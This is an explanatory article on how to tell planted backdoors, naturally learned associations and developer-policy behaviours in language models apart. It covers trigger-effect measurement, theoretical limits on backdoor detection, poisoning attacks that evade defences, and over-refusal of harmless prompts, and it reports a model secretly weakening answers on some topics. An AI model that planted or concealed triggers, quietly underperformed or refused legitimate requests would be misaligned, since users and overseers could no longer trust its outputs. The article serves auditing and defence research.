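# Telling planted, naturally occurring and policy-induced conditional behaviour apart in language models

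## Three origins of a conditional behaviour

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It predicts using its weights, a very large set of numbers that it learned in training and that are included in every copy of it. Developers first train a base model on general text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant and applies the developer's rules to it. Conditional behaviour is anything the finished model does more or less often when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, a language or the name of a group of people, whether or not anyone chose it. Much conditional behaviour is what users want, such as an answer in French to a question in French. Some of it surprises even the developer, and someone then has to find out what caused it.

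Suppose a model will write a wedding toast for any couple unless the request mentions that they belong to one particular religion, in which case it apologises and declines. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of safety behaviour in language models, reports that real models can behave similarly, and that demographic keywords alone can trigger a refusal even when the prompt has no harmful intent. In that audit, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, refused 2.80% of the prompts in a benchmark that contains only harmless ones.

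The missing toast could have three origins, and the user would read the same apology in each case. Somebody may have added a few hundred examples to the training data, without the developer noticing, in which requests that mention this religion receive an apology. The model may instead have learned, without any tampering, to associate the religion's name with abuse and moderators' warnings because the name mostly appears next to them in the training text. Or the developer may have written a rule about religious content and enforced it, perhaps in training or with a filter.

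Planted behaviour is conditional behaviour that someone inserts deliberately without the developer's open authority. They usually do this by poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns a chosen behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the result a "model backdoor" and distinguishes it from malware hidden in a model's files. Malware is code that scanners can look for, whereas a backdoor is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned.

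A naturally occurring conditional behaviour is one that a model learns from data nobody arranged to teach it. Security researchers often call this a "natural backdoor". *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which examines models for program code, uses the term for trigger-like vulnerabilities that emerge unintentionally from benign training data.

Policy-induced behaviour follows from the developer's rules. The developer may apply them in training, in the system prompt or in the serving layer. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer or the operator of a service places before the user's message. The serving layer is the filters, routers and other software around the model in a hosted service. As a side effect, policy training can also teach a model something that no rule required. In the wedding example, the rule may have covered only abuse, while most of the training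 examples of abuse happened to mention the one religion.

### The trigger effect

Before asking about origin, an evaluator needs to know that the behaviour really depends on the trigger, and by how much. The trigger effect measures this:

trigger effect = P(behaviour | trigger) − P(behaviour | no trigger)

P(behaviour | trigger) is the share of answers that show the behaviour when the trigger is present. P(behaviour | no trigger) is the same share on inputs that are identical in every other respect. For the wedding toast the numbers might be:

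- With the religion mentioned: 46 refusals in 200 requests, or 23%.
- With the mention removed: 4 refusals in the same 200 requests, or 2%.

The trigger effect is 21 percentage points. If the answers are independent, its standard error is the square root of (0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce an effect this large. A negative trigger effect means the trigger makes the behaviour rarer.

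Triggers vary widely in how reliably they produce the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained three small models to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt touched on a certain subject. One model answered anything related to fruit by saying that it did not like fruit. The three models gave the fixed reply to 91%, 96% and 91% of 100 prompts with the trigger, and to 1%, 1% and 0% of 100 prompts without it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a much weaker effect. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, then asked it questions unrelated to recipes. It gave a malicious answer 8.7% of the time to a user who said he was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who said he was bored on a road trip.

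Most of the effort goes into keeping the inputs otherwise identical. Swapping "road" for "fishing" changes little else. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) inserted each of 41 group names into 800 templates, which gave 32,800 prompts. For every model tested, Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities, and Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. The templates ask for abusive text, so refusal is the right answer, and the finding is that some groups are protected more than others. The method would work equally well for harmless requests, such as wedding toasts.

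Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the company's account of why its models had started putting goblins into their metaphors. Responses under the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The ratio alone doesn't show that the personality triggers the behaviour, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask it different questions.

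A large trigger effect shows that there is a behaviour to explain, but the formula can't identify the behaviour's origin. In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula to define a "semantic backdoor", one whose trigger is a concept rather than a rare string. The target output must be far more probable with the trigger than without it. They apply this definition both to deliberate poisoning and to accidental effects of biased data, and concede that the two are difficult to tell apart.

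### Where a cause can enter

A cause can enter at any of four places, and each of them is open to more than one origin.

General training text comes first. Developers gather it from the web and other large collections, along with whatever associations it contains. Somebody can also plant a trigger at this stage. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyses the Gaperon models, which carry harmless triggers that their makers planted for safety research. Developers also apply policy when they decide what to filter out before training.

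In post-training the developer chooses the data much more carefully, though accidents still happen. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model whose full training data has been released by its developer, the research institute Ai2. Tülu 3 sometimes produced unrequested code when a question used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset. Ai2 chose that dataset to teach coding, not to tie code to elaborate words. The behaviour is therefore naturally occurring, even though it probably entered at a late and closely managed stage.

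The system prompt changes what the model reads and leaves the weights alone, so a behaviour that depends only on the prompt will not appear when someone runs the weights without it. If an operator adds a line to the prompt and later deletes it, an evaluator who tests after the deletion will not see the behaviour that line caused.

Conditional behaviour can also come from the serving layer rather than the model. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever a conversation included certain personal names, such as "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the output. The same names caused no problems through OpenAI's API, which is good evidence that the weights were not responsible.

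Hosted services also redirect some requests to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and a request that looks like risky offensive security work may go to the older Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which legitimate security work may go to GPT-5.2 if automated systems misclassify it. When a researcher measures a trigger effect through a hosted service, the answers with the trigger may therefore come from one model and the answers without it from another.

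### Location, cause and intent

Arguments about conditional behaviour often confuse three questions: where the behaviour sits (in the weights, the system prompt or the serving layer), which text, training step, instruction or filter caused it, and whether anyone intended it and had the authority to put it there. Answering one rarely settles the others. For example, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the raw weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and found that it refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. This locates the refusals in the weights but does not show whether anyone intended them.

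Keeping the questions apart helps with cases that otherwise seem to belong nowhere.

A model may learn a conditional behaviour from text that was written to persuade people and that a developer later collected with the rest of the web, as can happen with the output of state media. The behaviour is in the weights and comes from the general training text. It is naturally occurring, because the publisher meant to influence human readers and nobody arranged the text to change a model. If the same publisher starts writing articles in the hope that developers will train on them, the resulting behaviour is planted, even if the articles are identical. Inspecting the weights will not reveal the difference, because it lies in the publisher's intention. Dubiński and colleagues point to a similar ambiguity on a smaller scale. Harmful examples can reach a training set by accident or through poisoning,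 and in either case features of those examples may become triggers.

A rule that a developer trains into the weights looks much like poisoning from the outside, because in both cases somebody chose a trigger and a response and trained the model to connect them. The difference is authority, and the definition of planted behaviour specifies "open" authority because a developer can also train in a rule secretly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at its launch in June, weakened its answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, so a user could receive a worse answer without knowing it. But Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, so the behaviour was policy-induced, however poorly users understood it. If the company had told nobody, the behaviour would count as planted by the developer. The practice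 has since become more visible. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 describes how flagged requests stop or go to another model, and how users can turn off the automatic switch.

The Gaperon triggers are a borderline case of the opposite kind. Gaperon's developers deliberately inserted them into the weights using an attacker's methods, but did so openly. Such a model is called a model organism, meaning a model that researchers have given a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it.

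Behaviour caused by an unauthorised edit to a system prompt also counts as planted, even though it involves no poisoning and leaves no trace in the weights. xAI blamed such an edit for some of its chatbot Grok's answers in 2025. Many writers use "backdoor" only for behaviour stored in the weights, and a search of the weights alone will miss behaviour that comes from the prompt.

Side effects of policy training are the hardest to classify, because they are only partly intended. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to resist false premises and to flatter the user less. Roughly 250 of them concern fictitious inventions, such as James Watt's airplane. Murray and colleagues found that the trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question took the same form. Ai2 wanted a model that pushes back and authorised the data,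 but nobody intended this denial.

Even a safety measure can create a trigger in this way. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on harmful examples with an added statement that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in that setting, hoping the model will not carry the behaviour elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved again when the system prompt resembled the added statement in form, even where it meant the opposite.

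The goblins in OpenAI's models show how a side effect of training can spread beyond its trigger. OpenAI rewarded playful metaphors only under the Nerdy personality, and unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. As creature metaphors became more common under that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. An evaluator who started after this spread and measured only the difference between the two conditions could have missed how much of the habit outside the Nerdy personality came from the same reward.

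### What depends on the answer

Reporting that a behaviour was planted means accusing somebody, perhaps an outside attacker, a supplier of data or an employee with access. The developer then has a security incident and has to find the altered examples, learn who supplied them and what else that person touched, and probably retrain from a version that predates them. Naturally occurring behaviour has no culprit in that sense, though the people who assembled the data may have been careless. They can remove the misleading examples or add others to balance them. If the behaviour is policy-induced, the dispute is with the developer, or with a law that binds the developer, over whether the rule is a good one and whether users ought to know about it. Retraining will not help while the developer still wants the rule. If the behaviour is instead an unintended side effect of training the model to follow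 the rule, the developer can keep the rule but needs to improve the training.

An evaluator who mistakes the effect of a lopsided dataset for sabotage accuses innocent people. If the evaluator blames the dataset when someone planted the behaviour, the attacker keeps their access.

Where a behaviour is located also affects how it can be fixed. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that users could run to remove the instruction and allow the creatures again. The block on "David Mayer" was easier to undo. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block, without changing the model,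 about a week after users on Reddit first raised it.

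## Why outputs alone cannot settle the origin

An evaluator cannot determine the origin of the wedding model's apology by questioning the model, however many questions they ask. As with the state-media articles, identical training text produces the same model whatever its supplier intended, apart from the random variation between any two training runs.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can count on poisoned data looking different from ordinary data without assuming something about what ordinary data looks like. They write about image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Many defences treat poisoned pictures as outliers and use methods from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. Those methods rely on knowing the rough shape of the clean data,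 for instance that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without one, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data.

Their examples use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Because the labels were still correct and hats were already present in the collection, though rare, the planted trigger could pass for a quirk of the photographs.

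An ordinary, unaltered ImageNet classifier answered "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball was added to a picture. Earlier work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, found that adding antlers to other pictures pushes a classifier towards "deer". A tester who saw only how the classifier reacted to hats and tennis balls would have no grounds for calling the hat sabotage and the tennis ball an accident.

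These demonstrations don't prove that every planted trigger can hide so well. Khaddaj and colleagues concede that their hat pictures are only somewhat realistic and would need better editing to look untouched. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a more general limit on detection. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether an attacker poisons part of the training set, and a detector must determine whether this happened. The detector has the training examples and a full description of clean data, and lacks only a description of the attack. If the examples can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. This holds even when poisoned and clean examples barely overlap.

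Detection can become feasible when there are finitely many possible examples, but it usually requires an impractical amount of data. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a training set of handwritten digits would need at least 10^942 images for a detector to be wrong at most 10% of the time against every attack. For a tiny table of flower measurements, the minimum is around ten rows. An evaluator who has only the model's weights has less information than their detector does, and one who has only its outputs has even less, so the result applies to both.

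The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible attack. Detectors can still work against particular attacks, and many do. If the detector also had an exact description of the poisoned examples, the problem would become a standard test between two known distributions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. They suspect that poisoned data alone would not achieve this.

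### What earlier defences assume

If every working detector has to assume something, it helps to know what. Khaddaj and colleagues find four assumptions in earlier defences, each of which can fail:

- Poisoned and clean examples look different in the network's internal representations, so the defender can search there for outliers. An attacker who expects this can construct poisoned examples that blend in.
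- The trigger has a particular form, for instance a small patch. The hat breaks this assumption without looking suspicious.
- Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean inputs. Carefully made examples with correct labels can help, and then escape notice.
- The features that a model needs for good accuracy occur in more examples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare, so defences that rely on this can guarantee safety only against small numbers of poisoned examples.

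A trigger's size does not reliably show whether someone planted it. Scanners find natural triggers in models that nobody tampered with, and *EX-RAY* (2021), a study of image models, points out that these can be small while planted triggers can be as large as any natural object. The paper describes separating natural from injected backdoors as an open problem.

### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, about how much a feature affects what the model learns. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "names this religion". A feature's support is the set of training examples that have it. The support of a planted trigger includes every poisoned example.

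The output function g(k) describes how a model behaves on inputs with the feature when exactly k of its training examples had it. To estimate g(k), an experimenter trains many models on random subsets of the data, picks those trained on exactly k examples with the feature, and averages their output on examples with the feature that they did not train on. The output can be any number that measures the behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues use the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one.

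The strength of the feature at k is the change from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose five training examples name the religion from the wedding requests, five others ask for a toast that insults the bride, and all ten end in an apology. Here g(k) is the probability that the trained model refuses a new request with the feature. The numbers are invented.

| k | g(k), names the religion | s(k) | g(k), insults the bride | s(k) |
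|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.92 | – | 0.96 | – |

The model nearly always refuses insulting toasts, but it would have done so without the five examples because it had learned from other insulting requests. Together the examples add only 0.06 to the refusal rate, so whether a toast is insulting is a weak feature. Naming the religion is a strong feature, since the third example alone raises the refusal rate from 0.40 to 0.75.

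Strength can therefore distinguish a behaviour that depends on a few particular examples from one that the rest of the data would have produced without them. It can't show who wrote those examples, because the table would be the same if the five religious refusals had come from an overzealous moderator's archive.

### The strongest-feature assumption

The new assumption is that a planted trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature with equally large support. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by what an attacker needs. The model should behave well on inputs with the trigger before any poisoning, so g(0) is low, and misbehave on them once all the poisoned examples have been added, so g is then high. g must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. In the invented table, it rises by 0.90 over five steps, an average of 0.18, so at least one step must be 0.18 or more.

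If some natural feature is stronger than the planted one, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. This is sensible for someone who wants a safe classifier, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know how a feature arose, because it treats a strong natural feature and a successful attack as the same problem.

In one experiment, researchers put a small red square into 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, relabelled those pictures as a single category, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more red squares a model had trained on, the more strongly it assigned other pictures with a red square to that category. The number of red squares did not affect its output on clean pictures.

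A defender doesn't know to look for a red square, so the detection method has to find the strongest feature without a description of it. It first uses the 100,000 models to estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other example. These estimates come from datamodels, simple formulas that predict a model's output by adding up one weight for each example the model was trained on. Poisoned examples should strongly reinforce one another, so the method searches for the group of examples with the greatest mutual effect. Commercial software took several days to find the best group exactly, so Khaddaj and colleagues start from a random group and keep swapping examples in and out while the total mutual effect increases. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then remove the examples that end up in the final groups most often.

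They tested the method on eight standard attacks on CIFAR-10, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the pictures. Some attacks changed the labels and others kept them correct. Since the researchers knew which pictures they had poisoned, they could first check the assumption by measuring how often a poisoned picture had a higher estimated strength than a clean one. The figure was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven of the eight attacks, compared with 50% for guessing.

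In the remaining attack it was only 60.9%. The attack had poisoned 5% of the pictures, so a random half of the data contained enough of them for the models to learn the trigger completely. Adding more poisoned pictures made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The same thing happens at k = 4 in the invented table, where the religion looks no stronger than the insults. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the figure for this attack rose from 60.9% to 99.34%.

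The full search, which isn't told which pictures are poisoned, ranked poisoned pictures above clean ones 74.4% to 95.5% of the time. That was still good enough for a defence. After the researchers removed the top-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth for the attack that had caused trouble) and retrained, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks and worse against the other two.

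All eight datasets were poisoned, however, which limits what the results show about origin. Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so the method would still rank its examples, and a defender who removed the top tenth would be removing clean ones. The tests do not measure the false-alarm rate on clean datasets. Pichler and colleagues find the same gap in almost all the defences they reviewed.

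### From images to text

The central argument carries over easily to text because it doesn't depend on anything specific to images. A feature can be a word or a topic, and the output can be the probability of a refusal. Pichler and colleagues' theorem is also no less restrictive for detectors that work on text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible passages of 100 units. That far exceeds the roughly 10^236 possible black-and-white digit images, for which they already put the minimum training set at 10^116 images.

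Text classifiers can learn trigger-like associations that nobody planted. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case involving classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they saw a word such as "nobody" or "never", because such words mostly appeared in contradictions in the training data. A poisoner who pairs a nonsense word with a chosen label creates the same kind of association on purpose.

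The measurements carry over less well. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but a text generator can respond in countless ways, so researchers have to choose what to count. A feature may be strong when the measured output is outright refusal and weak when it is a subtle fault in code. Topics also lack sharp boundaries, so people may disagree even about the support. Language models also go through several kinds of training, and five examples in post-training may have much more effect than the same five in the general training text. In that case, g depends on where the examples appear as well as on how many there are.

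Such experiments also take a lot of computation. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) ran what may be the nearest equivalent for text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They measured how much better a model predicts a document when that document was in its training data, which roughly corresponds to the step from k = 0 to k = 1 for a feature that only one document has. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. The models had only about 112 million weights, which is very small by current standards, but the researchers considered full datamodels infeasible even at that size. Varying the number of training documents with one chosen feature takes less computation, but experimenters must already know which feature to study.

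Zhang and colleagues also found large effects that arose without an attacker. The largest came from unusual but naturally occurring documents, namely text in capital letters, tables, and pages that mixed languages. Including one news item written in capitals in the training data raised the model's accuracy on that item by 65 percentage points. For routine stock-market notices, which exist in many near-identical copies, the gain was under 4 points. Training data contains a lot of unusual text, so a language model's strongest feature could easily be accidental.

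This literature does not cover policy-induced behaviour. When a developer trains in a rule with thousands of consistent examples, the rule's trigger may well be the strongest feature in the post-training data, and the strongest-feature method would then flag the rule as an attack. A rule that exists only in the system prompt or the serving layer has no support in the training data, so no value of k could reveal it.

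### How evidence still shifts belief

Evaluators can still learn something from outputs. The theorems concern certainty against every possible attacker, whereas an investigator usually wants to know which explanation has become more likely. The investigator can calculate this with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each origin before the finding (the prior) by the probability of seeing that finding if that origin were the true one (the likelihood). Each product is then divided by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one.

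Suppose an evaluator initially gives the wedding refusals a 2% chance of being planted, a 58% chance of being naturally occurring and a 40% chance of being policy-induced. Further tests show that the model refuses when a request uses one rare spelling of the religion's name, but writes the toast when it uses the usual spelling. A planted trigger might well produce this pattern, so the evaluator gives the pattern a probability of, say, 0.5 if the behaviour was planted. A rule about religion would be unlikely to depend on a rare spelling, and an accidental association would probably attach to the usual one, so the evaluator gives the pattern a probability of 0.02 under each of the other two origins.

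| Origin | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 34% |
| Naturally occurring | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.0116 | 39% |
| Policy-induced | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0080 | 27% |

The finding is 25 times as likely under planting as under either alternative, so it raises the probability of planting from 2% to about 34%. That increase is large enough that it would justify an investigation, but it is still more likely than not that the refusals have an innocent cause. The finding also does not help distinguish accident from policy, because it is equally likely under both.

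A second finding with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of planting to about 93%, but only if it were independent of the first. Another test of the same rare spelling would add little new evidence. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If accidental associations attach to rare spellings 10% of the time instead of 2%, the probability of planting after the first finding is only 13%. With the original likelihoods but a prior of 0.2%, it is about 5%.

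The conclusion therefore depends on how the likelihoods are estimated. For planted behaviour, researchers can build many model organisms, run the same test on each and count how often the finding appears. This covers only the attacks that the researchers thought of. Pichler and colleagues argue that a defender should expect the attacker to adapt to the test, which would make the true likelihood lower than the measured one. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, give some theoretical support for the idea that a planted trigger should stand out. They show that attacks with a constant trigger work best when the poisoned data lies well away from the clean data. They extend the theory to generative models, but they tested that part only on a generator of handwritten digits. Natural text also contains many oddities, so a strange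 trigger is weaker evidence of planting than it first appears.

For estimating how likely a finding is when the behaviour occurs naturally, the obvious source is a large set of models that nobody has tampered with. He and colleagues ran inputs carrying the triggers of three standard attacks through text classifiers trained on clean data. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label between 0.6% and 59.0% of the time, depending on the attack and the task. The highest figure came from an attack that rewrites whole sentences, and they suspect that the rewriting sometimes spoils the meaning. Without this comparison, a tester might have taken the 59% as a sign of poisoning. However, these figures are shares of inputs, and a likelihood for the wedding case would require the share of clean models that show the finding.

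He and colleagues also tested a filter on training examples, and their results come closer to giving likelihoods directly. The filter flags examples containing words whose association with a label is extreme. When the attack inserted rare words into film reviews, the filter caught all the poisoned reviews and flagged almost no clean ones, so a flag was nearly conclusive evidence of poisoning. When the attack inserted a whole sentence, the filter again caught every poisoned review but also flagged 24.6% of the clean ones, so a poisoned review was only about four times as likely to be flagged as a clean one. For news articles with rewritten sentences, the ratio was about six. The same flag can be strong or weak evidence depending on the kind of attack, which an investigator seldom knows. He and colleagues also poisoned a fifth of the training data in these tests, and a real attacker might alter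 far less.

None of these studies includes a model that follows a developer's rule, so they cannot show how likely the observed behaviour would be if a policy had caused it. An evaluator would have to estimate that likelihood from models whose rules are public, or ask the developer what the rules were. The priors are even harder to estimate, because a count of known attacks omits undiscovered ones.

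## The comparison that each pair of origins requires

An evaluator learns more about where a behaviour came from by switching a suspected cause on and off than by collecting more outputs. The suspected cause may be a batch of training examples, a stage of training or a system prompt. The evaluator measures the trigger effect with the cause present, measures it again with the cause absent, and subtracts:

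difference = trigger effect with the suspected cause − trigger effect without it

Comparing trigger effects is safer than comparing raw rates, because many changes make a behaviour more common with or without the trigger. A system prompt with instructions to be cautious might raise the wedding model's refusals by five points whether or not the request mentions the religion. The trigger effect would stay at 21 points, so the prompt wouldn't explain that effect.

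Which cause to switch depends on which origins are in dispute.

| Question | What changes | What stays the same | What each answer predicts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted or natural? | The suspect examples: present, absent, or replaced by ordinary text on the same topic | All other data and the training recipe | Planted: the effect needs the suspect examples. Natural: other text usually produces it without them | Random variation between training runs; loss of the topic along with the examples; an innocent source for the examples |
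| Natural or policy, if the rule is in the prompt? | The developer's system prompt | Weights, requests and sampling settings | Policy: the effect shrinks without the prompt. Natural: it persists | Any long prompt may alter behaviour; hidden filters |
| Natural or policy, if the rule is in the training? | Base model or post-trained model | General training text and requests | Natural: the base model often shows traces. Policy: the effect first appears in post-training | Base models answer in a different form; accidents also happen in post-training |
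| Does the behaviour follow the rule or the data? | Whether the rule covers a topic, and how common the topic is in the data | Task and wording | Policy: rare topics under the rule also trigger it. Natural: common topics outside the rule do | Unpublished rules; topics on which both predictions agree |
| Planted or policy? | The training stage and the source of the data | The rest of the training | Both can predict the same behaviour, so only records separate them | Missing or false records |
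| Rule or side effect? | Whether an incidental feature accompanies the rule's examples | The rule and the amount of training on it | Rule: the behaviour stays within the rule. Side effect: it follows the incidental feature | A rule too vague to have clear limits |

### Planted or natural

Suppose we suspect 300 training examples from one supplier, all of which mention the religion. The test should compare three models: one trained with those examples, one trained without them, and one trained with 300 replacements that mention the same religion in the same kinds of request but end in ordinary toasts. The third model is needed because the original examples may contain most of what the model learned about this religion, so a model trained without them may answer differently just because it knows less about it.

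Suppose the trigger effect is 21 points when the model is trained with the suspect examples. If it is still 20 points after they are removed, something else in the data is enough to produce it. If it falls to 2 points both when they are removed and when they are replaced with examples on the same topic that don't apologise, the apologies caused it. If it falls to 2 points after removal but stays at 21 with the replacements, training on the topic caused it, regardless of the answers in the examples.

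Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, matched training data in a similar way. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice produced a far smaller shift, so medical subject matter alone can't explain the change.

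Training runs vary at random, so testing one pair of models on ten thousand prompts shows how those two models differ, but not whether another pair trained the same way would differ similarly. An evaluator needs several training runs in each condition and should treat runs, not prompts, as the independent samples.

Training settings also need to match. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes resuming training from several saved versions of a model. Under the original schedule, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, differed between those versions. The experiments used the same rate for all of them so that its effect would not be confused with that of the amount of clean data.

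Few evaluators can retrain a large model, so they sometimes have to compare related models instead. For example, a developer may have released two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on the supplier's data. Such versions usually differ in other ways too, so the evaluator should check how much trigger effects vary among versions trained without the suspect data.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind can show only which examples caused the behaviour, not who wrote them or why. If the behaviour persists after those examples are removed, it could still have been planted, because somebody may have put similar examples elsewhere.

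### Natural or policy

If the developer's rule is in the system prompt, the evaluator can run the same weights with and without that prompt and cross this with the presence of the trigger. This gives a factorial design, meaning one that tests every combination of the factors. The following refusal rates are invented:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Trigger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
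| Without the developer's prompt | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| With the developer's prompt | 11% | 31% | 20 points |

The difference between the two trigger effects is (31 − 11) − (12 − 10) = 18 points, so 18 of the 20 points depend on the prompt. On requests without the trigger, the prompt raises refusals by only one point. An evaluator who compared only 12% with 31% would have counted that point as part of the trigger effect.

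With 400 independent answers in each cell, the 18 points have a standard error of about 3.6, which gives a 95% interval from 11 to 25. The interval for the remaining 2 points is about −2 to 6, so the weights may have a modest trigger effect of their own or none.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when the starting rates are very different, so it helps to check the odds of refusal too (refusals divided by non-refusals). The trigger multiplies these odds by 1.2 without the prompt and by 3.6 with it, which supports the same conclusion.

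Even a prompt that doesn't mention religion could produce the 18 points. It might only tell the model to avoid controversy, and the model might have learned from its training text to associate this religion with controversy. The effect then needs both the policy and the natural association, so the 18 points can't be sensibly divided between them. A control prompt of the same length and tone, without the suspected instruction, at least shows whether that instruction matters.

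To test whether the developer trained a rule into the weights, an evaluator needs to compare the base model with the post-trained one. Base models continue text and don't reliably follow requests, so comparing refusal counts would be unfair. The evaluator can instead give both models the same request for a toast and compare the probabilities they assign to an apology and to a toast as the next words.

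A trigger effect that is missing from the base model can still come from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing answers to matched prompts with and without the element that should induce it. For belief bias, in which prior beliefs affect judgements about whether an argument is valid, post-training moved the score of one model, T5, from −0.03 to 0.50 and that of another, OLMo, from 0.04 to −0.32. A researcher who compared only the scores before and after post-training would attribute both changes to the post-training data.

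The researchers then trained each base model on its own instruction dataset and on the other model's, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly brings out tendencies that earlier training had shaped. They found support in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two shared datasets. However, OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the pattern may not come from their training text alone. Refusals may also behave differently from cognitive biases.

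The opposite mistake is also possible, because a trigger effect that first appears in post-training may be an accident of the data rather than the result of a rule, as with Tülu 3's response to "elucidate".

When the developer has published the rule, the evaluator can look for requests where the rule and the training data would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the rule forbids writing texts for religious ceremonies, and the model refuses to write wedding toasts for one religion. If the rule explains the refusals, the model should also refuse to write a wedding toast for a tiny religion that hardly appears in its training data, but should write an office-party toast that mentions the first religion. If the model refuses because the first religion often appears beside abuse in the training data, it should write the wedding toast for the tiny religion and refuse the office-party toast. Requests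 for a wedding toast in the first religion can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a refusal.

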